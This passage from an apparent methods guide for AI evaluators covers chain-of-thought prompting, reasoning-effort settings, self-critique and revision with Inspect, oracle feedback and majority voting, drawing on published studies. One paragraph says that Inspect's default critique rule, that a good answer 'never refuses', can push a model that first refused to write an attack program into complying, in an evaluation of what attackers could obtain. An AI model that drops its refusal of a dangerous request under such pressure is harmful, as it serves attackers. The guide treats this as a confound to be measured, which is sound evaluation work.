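MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, seemed to be an exception, because step-by-step prompts improved the overall score. Sprague and colleagues therefore separated the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. As much as 95% of the total gain came from those with an equals sign. This split depends partly on how the model answered, since the sign may appear only because the model chose to calculate something. Still, evaluators can easily repeat the check on other mixed tests.

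Sprague and colleagues also tested which part of the work the written steps helped with. Models first turned a mathematics problem into a short Python program, which served as a plan. They then answered directly from the plan or worked through it step by step, or the researchers ran the program. On many datasets, having a plan accounted for only part of the gain. The models usually also had to work through it, and running the program was better still in most cases. This fits the explanation from the cup puzzle that the steps help the model keep track of intermediate results, which ordinary software does more reliably.

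*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a 2025 Wharton School report by Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, tested eight models on 198 doctoral-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark. It measured consistency as well as average accuracy, with each question asked 25 times under each prompt. Among the five models without built-in reasoning, "Think step by step" raised average accuracy by 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with a request for a direct answer. GPT-4o-mini had the smallest gain of the five, 4.4 points, which was not statistically significant.

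The results were quite different when a question counted only if the model answered it correctly all 25 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by 10.1 points and GPT-4o showed no significant change, but the other three models got significantly worse, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, which lost 17.2 points.

Average accuracy can rise while this stricter measure falls, because reasoning varies between attempts and occasionally leads a model to a wrong answer on a question it would otherwise get right. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly every time when it answers directly, and 95% of the time when it reasons. Its average on that question falls by only five percentage points, but its chance of giving 25 correct answers in a row drops from 100% to 28%. That drop matters more to the software company with an automatic code reviewer than to an attacker who needs one success and can check the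 result.

The other three models in the Wharton report had built-in reasoning. The added sentence raised average accuracy by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, and lowered it by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also lost 13.1 points on the all-25 measure. These three models took 20–80% longer to answer, which added about 10 to 20 seconds. The models without built-in reasoning took 35–600% longer, but this added only 5 to 15 seconds.

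More elaborate instructions can also lower scores. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) compared a plain step-by-step prompt on GSM8K with one that added strict rules, including a ban on outside common sense. The rules raised GPT-4o's score from 93% to 97% but lowered GPT-5's from 96.36% to 94.00%, apparently by making the model read questions too literally. Khan calls this reversal the "Prompting Inversion".

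The evidence for the inversion is fairly weak. The GPT-4o result comes from 100 problems and rests on four that the model solved only with the stricter prompt. If chance alone decided those four, they would all favour the same prompt one time in eight. The GPT-5 comparison used 1,317 problems, so the difference is harder to attribute to chance, but Khan ran each problem only once. The GPT-5 version name he gives also includes a date about ten months before OpenAI released the model. The safest conclusion is that evaluators should retest an old prompt before using it with a new model.

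### Getting a real direct answer

The gain from a step-by-step instruction depends on what the evaluator compares it with. A model told to give only its answer often still reasons in the reply, even with its built-in reasoning switched off. The "direct" score then already includes some of the benefit the evaluator is trying to measure.

Ariel and colleagues measured this problem in 36 models, using two kinds of direct answer. For the *requested* answer, they told the model to give only its final answer, without any working. For the *forced* answer, they wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens. (They allowed 64 on one benchmark with long answers.)

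The most accurate of the 36 models was Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship that Ariel and colleagues ran with its reasoning mode off. On competition mathematics, it scored 2.7 points higher with step-by-step prompting than with requested answers, and 16.0 points higher than with forced answers. It wrote more than 16 tokens in 79% of its requested answers. They had 80 of its long answers checked, and all contained reasoning.

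A simple formula accounts for most of the difference. Let $C$ be accuracy with step-by-step prompting, $F$ accuracy with forced answers, and $w$ the share of requested answers that run past 16 tokens. If long answers are about as accurate as step-by-step ones, and short answers about as accurate as forced ones, then

$$\text{gain over requested answers} \approx (1 - w)(C - F)$$

For Qwen4-Max the formula gives $0.21 \times 16.0$, or 3.4 points, which is close to the 2.7 the researchers measured. It worked less well on school mathematics. It failed on the HotpotQA benchmark, where many answers are long names, so a long reply doesn't indicate reasoning.

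In about one in five pairs of models, changing the kind of direct answer used for comparison reversed which model gained more from step-by-step prompting. Firmer wording helped only partly. Even when the researchers banned working "under any circumstances", the 29 smaller open models gave long answers to a third of school mathematics questions. Meincke and colleagues used requested answers for the Wharton results, so models that reasoned anyway would have seemed to gain less than they did.

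Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, found the same behavior in six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. With its thinking mode off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote explicit reasoning in 99.9% of its replies to open-ended mathematics questions. Yes/no questions produced far less explicit reasoning. For the five models whose thinking mode could be turned off completely, a strict instruction to answer without reasoning lowered accuracy on the open-ended questions by about 15 points but hardly changed accuracy on yes/no questions.

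Forcing the answer had a much larger effect. When Lei and colleagues started the reply for four of the models, average accuracy on the open-ended questions fell from 84% to 33%. Some of that fall may come from the method. For example, the scorer took the first answer in the box even if the model later corrected it. Ariel and colleagues also warn that starting a reply and cutting it short can change how some models answer. A forced answer is therefore a useful lower reference point, but it is an unnatural way to use a model and doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasoning.

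### Reasoning settings as an elicitation choice

By the end of 2024, OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, to train its o1 models to reason before answering. The models learned to try different strategies and recognise their own mistakes. Other developers then trained similar models. Because these models already reason without being asked and have been trained extensively in how to do it, a general instruction to reason step by step adds little. It may mostly lengthen the visible explanation that follows the reasoning.

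The reasoning setting, in contrast, changes how much a model reasons. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, notes that OpenAI's reasoning models accept effort levels from none to max, and that open models often use the highest level by default. Two models at their default settings can therefore do very different amounts of reasoning. Ariel and colleagues report that the current flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off.

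Recent comparisons generally find that a model's reasoning setting affects its performance more than an instruction to reason step by step. Ariel and colleagues review a 2026 study by Preet and colleagues in which switching on reasoning added between 2.1 and 12.7 points, depending on the model, while prompting techniques added little. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (2026) found that, on one clinical task, the step-by-step instruction had inconsistent effects, but raising the reasoning effort of o3-mini and GPT-5 consistently reduced their errors.

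The effect can be very large. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether models follow the right instructions when these conflict and carry different levels of authority. GPT-5.4 scored 15.5% with no reasoning and 60.9% at high reasoning effort. An evaluator who reported only the first score would understate the model's performance on that test by about three-quarters.

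Two Claude models in the same experiment did worse when the reasoning-effort setting went from none to low, then recovered at medium and high. With the setting at none, they had reasoned in their replies. At low, they moved that work into the reasoning tokens. Someone who ran only those two settings could easily conclude that reasoning lowers Claude's performance on this task, even though the models reasoned at both settings.

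The highest effort setting doesn't always give the best results. In *MemoReason* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS-20B answered 90.8% of questions about real facts correctly at low effort, 94.3% at medium and 92.7% at high. The drop from medium to high was small but statistically significant. An evaluator looking for a model's best performance should therefore try several effort levels on the development set.

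An added instruction can still be worth testing when reasoning is off. In experiments by Lei and colleagues, "Think step by step" often restored visible reasoning on questions that models had been answering directly. The main exception was GPT-5.4, which still gave bare answers to most yes/no and multiple-choice questions. Before concluding that reasoning doesn't help on a task, the evaluator should read some replies to check that the model reasoned at all.

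### Tasks that reasoning makes worse

On some tasks, reasoning step by step lowers accuracy. To find such tasks, Liu and colleagues started with psychology experiments in which deliberation makes people perform worse (*Mind Your Step (by Step)*, 2025). Models also did worse with a chain of thought when they had to judge whether strings of letters followed a hidden grammar, recognise faces, or learn categories with exceptions. People often do such tasks by judging overall resemblance, and trying to state a rule can lead them to a wrong one. According to the review by Ariel and colleagues, strong models lost more accuracy on the grammar task than the weaker Llama 3.1 8B, so more capable models aren't necessarily less affected.

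Step-by-step reasoning can also hurt performance on very easy tasks, where there is little left to gain. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested models on operations with individual characters, such as recognising palindromes. Qwen3.6-27B did better without thinking in some of these tests, and thinking made almost no difference for Gemma4-31B. In *BrainBench* (2026), a set of commonsense puzzles, extended thinking helped when the model needed to reconsider what a speaker meant. It hurt on some trick questions about wording and physics, where the model sometimes started with the right answer and then changed it.

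A 2026 survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, describes a common pattern in which accuracy rises with the length of the reasoning, peaks and then falls. Question difficulty may explain some of the fall. Models tend to write more when a question is hard, so long chains of thought would be associated with wrong answers even if the extra length did no harm.

Experiments that change the length of the reasoning are more convincing. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that models failed more often on theory-of-mind questions, such as the Sally-Anne test, when their reasoning was long, and that limiting thinking tokens reduced the problem. Models also tended to start from the multiple-choice options and look for reasons to justify one. They did better when they had to reason first and then match their conclusion to the options. An evaluator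 can build this into a pipeline with two solvers, the first showing only the question and the second adding the options.

An average over a mixed benchmark can hide losses like these. If reasoning raises the score by 20 points on the half of the questions that involve calculation and lowers it by 10 on the other half, the overall score rises by 5, and the evaluator may never notice the drop. Evaluators can catch it by breaking the results down by question type before choosing one setting for the whole benchmark.

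### What to run

For most evaluations, three kinds of run on the development set are enough to separate the effect of the step-by-step instruction from the effect of the model's built-in reasoning.

| Run | Built-in reasoning | Instruction about reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Off, or the lowest level available | "Give only the final answer, without any working." |
| Step-by-step instruction | Same as for the direct answer | "Let's think step by step." |
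| Built-in reasoning | At least two higher levels, such as medium and the maximum | None |

Every prompt should end with the same request for the final answer, such as "Finish with a line that says ANSWER: followed by the number of the cup." Inspect's `chain_of_thought()` changes the layout of the response as well as the reasoning, so comparing it with a bare `generate()` call isn't a fair test of the reasoning instruction.

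The evaluator should record how many of the "direct" replies are longer than about 16 tokens and read a sample of the long ones. This takes very little effort, since 50 questions were enough to estimate the share of long replies accurately in the mathematics tests by Ariel and colleagues. If the share is high and the model's interface allows it, a run with forced answers will better show what the model can do without written reasoning. If the model always reasons, the first two runs compare prompts at low effort, and the evaluator should label them that way instead of calling either one "no reasoning".

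Reasoning tokens usually count as output, so a token limit that is high enough for a direct answer may cut off a high-effort run before the model answers. The limit should be high enough for the longest run, and the evaluator should report how often the model hit it, the average number of tokens and the cost per question. An evaluator who asks each question several times can report both average accuracy and the share of questions that the model gets right every time.

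A fourth run could add the step-by-step sentence to built-in reasoning. The Wharton results suggest this would change the score by about three points in either direction, which a small development set can't reliably detect. The money may be better spent on a run at another effort level.

The software company would carry forward the result for the setting its product uses, and the government agency would carry forward the best result on the development set. If the best setting varies by question type, the agency's pipeline can switch between settings, as a skilled attacker's could, provided the agency fixes the rule for switching before it looks at the test set.

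## Adding a round of self-critique and revision

A round of self-critique and revision raises the score only if the model fixes more drafts than it spoils. In experiments from 2023, models usually spoiled more than they fixed unless the software told them which drafts were wrong. Experiments from 2026 found gains for newer models, but many of those gains may have come from letting the model reason, since the revision prompt allowed reasoning and the draft prompt had asked for a bare answer.

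### What Inspect's critic sees

The critic in Inspect's `self_critique()` receives the original question and the draft, but not the system message or anything earlier solvers added to the question. One example evaluation in the UK AI Security Institute's current guide has a system message asking for very short answers to computer security questions. If an evaluator added `self_critique()` to it, the critic could easily fault a draft for being short, because it would be working without that instruction and the default critique prompt describes a good answer as one that "comprehensively answers the question".

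The critic receives even less of the question when the input is a list of chat messages. Its copy then contains only the text of the last message, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.solver* reference page. If that message is just an image, the critic gets the placeholder `[image]`, under a change the institute made in October 2026. With a reasoning model, the draft may contain only the answer, without the private reasoning behind it.

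On multiple-choice questions, a critic placed after Inspect's `multiple_choice()` solver doesn't see the answer options. Inspect stores the options separately from the input. The solver combines the two in a prompt when it calls the model, but the critic still receives only the original input. One sample in the Institute's guide is a question about the degree of a field extension, with the options 0, 4, 2 and 6. The right answer is 4, so a good draft may be little more than the letter B. The critic can work out that the degree is 4 but can't check whether B stands for 4.

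The model has the answer options when it revises, because `multiple_choice()` writes them into the user message and the revision call includes the whole conversation. But the critic didn't have them when it wrote its critique. If the critique includes the objection that "B" isn't a number, the model may change a correct answer.

The simplest remedy is to write the options into the input and use `generate()` with a scorer that reads the letter. Another is to copy the options into the sample's metadata and refer to them in a custom critique template. According to the reference page, a critique template can use metadata, but the code in the guide fills in only the question and the draft, so an evaluator should test this first. If Inspect shuffles the options, the letters in the metadata copy will be wrong.

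An evaluator who keeps `multiple_choice()` when adding self-critique should check whether its companion scorer, `choice()`, grades the draft or the revised answer. `choice()` may read the letter that `multiple_choice()` took from the draft, in which case the critique adds two calls per question and can't change the score. Running one sample in which the revision changes the letter will show which answer is graded.

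### What the default prompts add

Inspect's default critique prompt can change the score even if the critique is useless. It includes the rule that a good answer "NEVER refuses to answer", so if a model first refuses to write an attack program, the critique will probably push it to comply. That suits the government agency, which wants to know what attackers could get out of the model, but the agency should count these cases separately from corrected mistakes. The same rule would distort an evaluation of how often a model refuses dangerous requests or admits that it doesn't know something.

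Both default prompts are designed to keep correct drafts unchanged. If the draft is correct, the critic should reply only "The original answer is fully correct", and the model should then repeat its answer exactly. This works only if the critic can recognise a correct answer.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Solvers* page shows that the revision prompt also asks for just the answer, on a line that starts with "Answer:". With a scorer that requires such a line, this can create the same formatting artefact as `chain_of_thought()`. The instruction also keeps a model without built-in reasoning from working through a new answer before giving it. If the critic points out an arithmetic mistake without redoing the sum, the model has to produce the right number immediately. An evaluator can avoid both effects by rewriting the templates so that the draft and the revision allow the same reasoning and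 use the same final-line format.

### Counting fixed and spoiled answers

Let $p$ be the share of drafts that are right, $f$ the share of wrong drafts that the revision fixes, and $b$ the share of right drafts that it spoils. After revision, the right answers consist of the right drafts that survived, $p(1-b)$, and the wrong drafts that the model fixed, $(1-p)f$. The new accuracy is therefore

$$p' = p + (1-p)f - pb$$

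Revision helps only if $(1-p)f$ is larger than $pb$, or equivalently if

$$\frac{f}{b} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If half the drafts are right, revision helps as long as the model fixes a larger share of the wrong drafts than it spoils of the right ones. If 90% are right, $f$ has to be more than nine times $b$, because there are nine right drafts to spoil for every wrong one to fix. The condition is equivalent to $p < f/(f+b)$, so $f/(f+b)$ is the break-even accuracy. With the same $f$ and $b$, revision helps a model whose drafts are less accurate than this and hurts one whose drafts are more accurate.

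Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, published the numbers needed for this calculation. One of their tests used 400 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Converted from percentages to questions, the results for Claude Haiku 4.5 were:

| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision |
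|---|---|---|
| Right draft | 87 | 53 |
| Wrong draft | 51 | 209 |

Haiku got 140 of its 400 drafts right, or 35.0%. It fixed 51 of its 260 wrong drafts, so $f$ is 19.6%, and spoiled 53 of its 140 right ones, so $b$ is 37.9%. Revision would have raised accuracy only if $f/b$ exceeded 0.54. It was 0.52, so accuracy fell slightly, to 34.5%. The paper gives the fixed and spoiled answers as shares of all the questions, 12.75% and 13.25%, which can be added to and subtracted from 35.0% directly but aren't $f$ and $b$.

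The critique changed 104 answers, more than a quarter of the total, from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but the overall score barely moved because these changes nearly cancelled out. Preventing Haiku from changing right answers to wrong ones would raise the score by almost 13 points.

Gemini 3 Pro started at 84.0% on the same test, so revision would raise its score only if it fixed wrong drafts at more than 5.25 times the rate it spoiled right ones. It fixed 25% of its wrong drafts, not much more than Haiku, but spoiled only 3.5% of its right ones. That gave a ratio of 7.2 and a gain of about one point.

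### Feedback from the answer key

Madaan and colleagues (2023) introduced Self-Refine, in which a model drafts an answer, criticises it and revises it over several rounds. They reported gains, as did other groups that tested similar methods on reasoning problems. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) then showed that many of these gains came from how the researchers had set up their comparisons.

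In two of the earlier methods, RCI and Reflexion, software checked each answer against the answer key and stopped the revision as soon as the answer was right. This setup, called oracle feedback, makes $b$ zero because the model never revises a right draft. The new accuracy is then $p + (1-p)f$, which can't be lower than $p$ however bad the critiques are.

Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds of revision, with and without the answer key, on GSM8K (school mathematics), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday situations) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts). The scores are percentages.

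| Model and benchmark | Draft | Revised with answer key | One round without it | Two rounds without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

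Blind guessing would have produced most of GPT-3.5's gain on CommonSenseQA with the answer key. Each question has five options. If the software reveals that the draft is wrong, two different guesses from the remaining four options will include the right one half the time. GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of its drafts wrong, so guessing would have added about 12.1 points, compared with the measured gain of 13.9.

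Without the answer key, no model in these experiments improved on its drafts. GPT-3.5 kept its original answer on about three-quarters of the GSM8K questions. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to spoil a right one than to fix a wrong one. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the models' inability to judge whether their own reasoning is correct. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 is asked how much a man spends in 30 days if he eats two yogurts a day and four cost $5. It correctly calculates $75 in its draft, but when prompted to find problems with the answer, it reports a mistake that isn't there.

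That prompt implies there are problems to find, so Huang and colleagues also tried more neutral wording on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2. After one round, Llama 2's score on GSM8K fell from 62.0% to 43.5%, 46.5% or 58.0%, depending on the wording. GPT-4 Turbo lost between 0.5 and 3.5 points. These two models answered 200 questions per benchmark, so GPT-4 Turbo's losses amount to only one to seven questions, and the evidence that revision hurt it is much weaker than for Llama 2. All four models are now very old.

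Feedback on correctness is fair when the real user would also have it, as the criminal group in the government agency's evaluation would. A programmer can also run tests on a draft and show the model the errors. A pipeline for such users should include this feedback, which is more reliable than the model's opinion of its own work. The software company's reviewer has no list of the real flaws, so a pipeline that stopped revising once it had found them would overstate how well the product works.

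### Instructions missing from the first prompt

The other flaw that Huang and colleagues found affects Self-Refine itself. In one of its tests, the model had to write a text using all of 20 to 30 given words. Madaan and colleagues reported that the share of words included rose from 44% to 67% after revision. However, in their first prompt, they didn't clearly tell the model to use *all* the words. They told it to look for missing words in the feedback prompt, so the model received part of its instructions only after its first attempt.

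Huang and colleagues repeated the test on a version of GPT-3.5. With the original prompts, revision in the seven-call pipeline raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. They then added a sentence to the first prompt asking for a paragraph with all the words. A single call with this prompt scored 81.8%, and adding the original revision step lowered the score to 75.1%. Self-critique had appeared to succeed in the first version of the pipeline because the first prompt was vague.

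*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, found no consensus on the answer. According to Stav and colleagues, the survey concluded that studies often overstate how well LLMs correct themselves because they use impractical set-ups and unfair comparisons.

Huang and colleagues did not rule out that self-critique could help on other kinds of task. A model may be able to tell that its reply is rude or unsafe even if it can't find the error in a proof, so revision can improve tone and safety.

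### Gains with newer models

Stav and colleagues chose tasks where revision seemed more likely to help. In one, the satisfiability problem (SAT), the model gets a list of logical conditions and has to set each variable to true or false so that all the conditions hold. An example in the paper has 19 variables and 40 conditions. There are 524,288 ways to set the variables, but checking a proposed solution takes only 40 short steps.

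The other tasks were BBEH, multiple-choice questions from the expert-level test Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), and three word games: Codenames, Hangman and Wordle. In Codenames, the model gives a one-word clue that should lead a guesser to three target words and away from three decoys. The same model wrote, criticised and revised each answer, without tools or outside feedback. SAT, BBEH, HLE and Hangman scores are percentages, Wordle scores run from 0 to 1, and the maximum Codenames score is 3. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gain.

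| Test | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 34.6 → 65.0* | 75.6 → 93.6* | 78.6 → 92.7* | 60.7 → 82.9* | 97.0 → 100* |
| BBEH, short answer | 17.0 → 25.7* | 28.8 → 31.9* | 35.3 → 47.0* | 38.2 → 43.4* | 80.9 → 82.3* |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8* | 42.0 → 47.8* | 84.0 → 85.1 |
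| HLE, multiple choice | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0* | 16.5 → 23.5* | 34.2 → 35.4 |
| Wordle | 0.02 → 0.00 | 0.31 → 0.37* | 0.04 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.28* | 0.42 → 0.44 |
| Hangman | 34.2 → 35.8 | 42.9 → 43.8 | 42.5 → 51.7* | 46.7 → 48.8 | 55.8 → 58.3 |
| Codenames | 1.18 → 1.22 | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.95 → 1.03 | 1.20 → 1.29* | 1.89 → 2.07* |

"Gemini Pro" refers to two models. Google withdrew the preview of Gemini 3 Pro during the study, so Stav and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro for HLE, Wordle and Hangman.

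The next table gives the answers that each model fixed and spoiled, as percentages of all the questions.

| Test | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 32.5 / 2.1 | 17.9 / 0.0 | 14.5 / 0.4 | 22.6 / 0.4 | 3.0 / 0.0 |
| BBEH, short answer | 12.7 / 4.1 | 9.9 / 6.8 | 14.1 / 2.4 | 14.8 / 9.6 | 1.8 / 0.4 |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 8.5 / 9.8 | 12.8 / 13.3 | 7.0 / 3.3 | 15.5 / 9.8 | 4.0 / 2.9 |
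| HLE, multiple choice | 9.0 / 6.0 | 11.0 / 8.5 | 15.0 / 8.5 | 15.5 / 8.5 | 10.6 / 9.3 |

On SAT, where a model can check its answer, revision improved all five models, and four of them turned fewer than 1% of their correct drafts into wrong answers. Gains on the other tasks were smaller and less consistent. The paper reports that Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite improved by an average of 47% relative to its starting scores, but this figure depends heavily on Wordle, where a very low score tripled. Without Wordle, the average is about 20%.

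One Wordle result shows that noise can change a score even when self-critique does not change the answers. Mistral Large revised 0.0% of its guesses, so the critique had no effect on its play. Its score still fell from 0.018 to 0.003, even though the researchers had set the temperature to 0 to make the output as repeatable as possible.

### Did the critique cause the gains?

Stav and colleagues knew about the earlier criticisms and checked that their revision prompts added no new constraints, answers or facts about the task. But the prompts in their appendix differ in how much reasoning they encourage.

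| Test | Draft prompt | Revision prompt |
|---|---|---|
| BBEH, short answer | Give the exact short string or number | May think step by step |
| BBEH, multiple choice | Answer with one letter | May think step by step; the answer is a letter from A to F |
| HLE | Think step by step | Give revised step-by-step reasoning |
| SAT | Analyse the formula and give a solution | Check every condition one by one, then correct any errors |
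| Wordle and Hangman | Give a guess in brackets | Consider "another player's" guess and any better option, then accept or replace it |
| Codenames | Explain briefly, then give a clue | Analyse the clue, then accept or replace it |

For the short-answer BBEH questions, the draft prompt tells the model to act as a "precise short-answer engine". A critic then writes out an analysis, and the model may reason before it answers again. The comparison therefore combines the effects of critique and reasoning, and allowing the model to reason can raise scores a lot on its own. DeepSeek's 11.7-point gain on these questions might have come entirely from reasoning that a better draft prompt would have allowed from the start.

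The results for individual BBEH tasks fit well with the explanation that the revision stage helped by letting the models reason. Two language models rated how much reasoning each of the 23 tasks needs and how easy its answers are to verify. Average gains tended to be larger on tasks rated as needing more reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.54), as we would expect under this explanation, and on tasks whose answers were rated easier to verify (0.65).

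Zebra puzzles, a type of logic puzzle, had the largest average gain, 16.2 points. They have the highest rating for reasoning, 97 out of 100, but only 36 for verifiability. Accuracy fell by 4.3 points on film recommendations, which have very low ratings for both. The correlation with verifiability suggests that checking may also help, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of reasoning.

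Gemini 3 Pro offers a partial check because it reasons before answering, regardless of what the draft prompt asks for. It gained 1.4 points on the short-answer questions, the smallest gain of the five. It also had the fewest wrong drafts to fix, so this isn't conclusive.

The multiple-choice BBEH questions have the same flaw, but the average gain was only about 1.8 points, so letting the model reason doesn't guarantee much improvement. The revision prompt, unlike the draft prompt, also limits answers to the letters A to F. If a question has more than six options, this limit could make the model abandon a correct answer.

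On SAT, the draft prompt allows reasoning but includes no instruction to check the solution, while the revision prompt gives a detailed checking procedure. A single prompt with instructions to find a solution, check every condition and correct any errors might achieve much of the gain in one call. That result would still be good evidence that checking works on SAT, but it wouldn't show that the check needs a separate solver.

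HLE has the fairest prompts, since both stages ask for step-by-step reasoning. Across the five models, revision fixed 118 wrong answers and spoiled 78 correct ones, a net gain of about four percentage points. (Gemini's percentages match 161 questions instead of 200, presumably because the researchers left out questions on which a call failed.) But every model except Gemini spoiled between 52% and 77% of its correct drafts, and these models gained only because they had so few correct drafts to begin with.

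A model with a very low score can become more accurate by changing its answers at random. Suppose it gets 10% of five-option questions right and replaces every answer with a different option at random. It loses all its right answers but fixes a quarter of the wrong ones, so its accuracy rises to 22.5%. So the four weaker models' gains on HLE are poor evidence that they could recognise their mistakes.

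The prompts for Codenames are also fairly even, and four of the five models improved. Claude Haiku 4.5, which changed 98.7% of its clues, did worse. Stav and colleagues call this over-revision and suggest that an unusually high revision rate is a sign that the prompt needs work. A high rate isn't a reliable sign by itself, since Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed 85.0% of its clues and improved significantly.

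### Finding an error and fixing it

To fix a draft deliberately, a model has to notice that something is wrong, find the mistake and produce a better answer. Li (2026) measured these abilities separately in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*. Li had three older models solve 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems, then tested each model on its own wrong answers.

| | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku | DeepSeek-Chat |
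|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 168 | 148 | 30 |
| Recognised as wrong | 137 (82%) | 15 (10%) | 17 (57%) |
| Fixed without a hint | 45 (27%) | 43 (29%) | 5 (17%) |
| Fixed with the model's own guess at where the error was | 26 (15%) | 19 (13%) | 8 (27%) |

Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 15 of its 148 wrong drafts but fixed 43. So it fixed at least 28 answers that it hadn't identified as wrong when asked, probably by solving the problem again and getting a different result. A gain from a critique step may therefore come from the second attempt rather than the critique. GPT-3.5, by contrast, recognised most of its errors but couldn't fix them.

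Li concludes that hints about the location of the error hurt all three models, but the table shows that DeepSeek-Chat fixed more answers with them. He also describes an "accuracy-correction paradox", in which the strongest model, DeepSeek-Chat, fixes the smallest share of its errors, and suggests that its remaining errors are deeper. That explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak. DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors, so although it fixed 17% of them, its true correction rate could easily be as high as the other models' rates. The models also classified their own errors as deep or shallow.

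Li tested only wrong drafts, so the results give $f$ but not $b$. They still show how many right drafts each model could spoil before revision lowered its accuracy. GPT-3.5 fixed 45 drafts, so it would break even if it spoiled 45 of its 332 right ones, or 14%. DeepSeek-Chat would break even at 5 of 470, or about 1%. GPT-3.5's high detection rate is also hard to interpret, because a model that called every draft wrong would score 100%.

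Models can also correct mistakes before they finish a draft. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in the reasoning of open-weight models and found that the models, even those without special training in long reasoning, often corrected them within the same reply. A planted error may be easier to spot than one the model made itself. But if a model has already caught its simpler mistakes while reasoning, a separate critique step will have less to fix.

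### When to include a critique step

A critique step is most likely to help when the model can check an answer more reliably than it can produce one, as with logical conditions, schedules or required words. It is least likely to help on questions of recall or judgement, or when most drafts are already right. The software company should include the step only if its product will have one. The government agency should try it on the development set, but letting the model run its attacks and see the results will probably help much more.

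The draft prompt used for comparison should contain the full task description and allow as much reasoning as the revision prompt. Another useful test is a pipeline that shows the model its draft and asks it to answer again without any critique. If this pipeline scores equally well, the critique adds nothing. Spending the same money on independent new samples might improve scores more, and every multi-call pipeline should be compared with that alternative.

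Inspect normally scores only the final answer. To score the drafts too, the evaluator can add a small custom solver between `generate()` and `self_critique()` that calls Inspect's `score()` function and records the result. The solver must not put the score into the conversation or use it to decide whether to revise, because either would introduce oracle feedback.

| Count to log | What it helps the evaluator find out |
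|---|---|
| Right and wrong drafts, each split by whether the revised answer is right | $p$, $f$ and $b$ |
| Drafts the critic calls correct, split by whether they are | Whether the critic can tell right from wrong |
| Changed answers, including changes from one wrong answer to another | Whether the model revises too readily |
| Refusals that become answers | How much of the gain comes from the rule against refusing |
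| Drafts with the right answer in a format the scorer rejects | How much of the gain is an artefact |
| Tokens used and calls failed at each stage | What the step costs, and whether missing results affect the comparison |

If $b$ is high, the evaluator can try a more cautious prompt on the development set, such as one that tells the model to keep its answer unless the critique identifies a specific error. Such a prompt usually lowers $f$ too, so the evaluator should compare the new rates with the break-even condition before keeping the change.

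## Comparing the pipeline with repeated sampling at equal cost

Planning, self-critique and debate all make a model write more text, and extra text can raise accuracy regardless of its purpose. To find out whether a pipeline's design helped, an evaluator can compare it with asking the original question several times and taking the most common answer, using the same total number of tokens. In tests on small models, self-critique and debate rarely did better than this repeated sampling and often did worse. There is much less evidence about frontier models.

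### What voting can and can't do

*Self-consistency*, or voting, means taking the most common of several independent answers. The model writes several chains of thought at a non-zero temperature, so that they differ, and software counts the final answers. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) credits the method to a 2023 paper by Xuezhi Wang and colleagues and cites a gain of 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K.

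Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model has the same chance $p$ of giving the right one on every try. With an odd number of votes $n$, the chance that the majority is right is

$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If $p$ is 60% and there are five votes, the chances of exactly three, four and five right answers are 34.6%, 25.9% and 7.8%, so the chance that most of them are right is about 68%. If $p$ is 40%, the same sum gives about 32%. With 15 votes, the two figures move further apart, to 79% and 21%.

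Voting therefore makes the model's usual answer even more likely. If the model had a 60% chance of answering correctly on half of a benchmark's questions and a 40% chance on the other half, voting would leave the average at 50%. It raises the overall score only if it gains more on the questions the model usually gets right than it loses on those it usually gets wrong.

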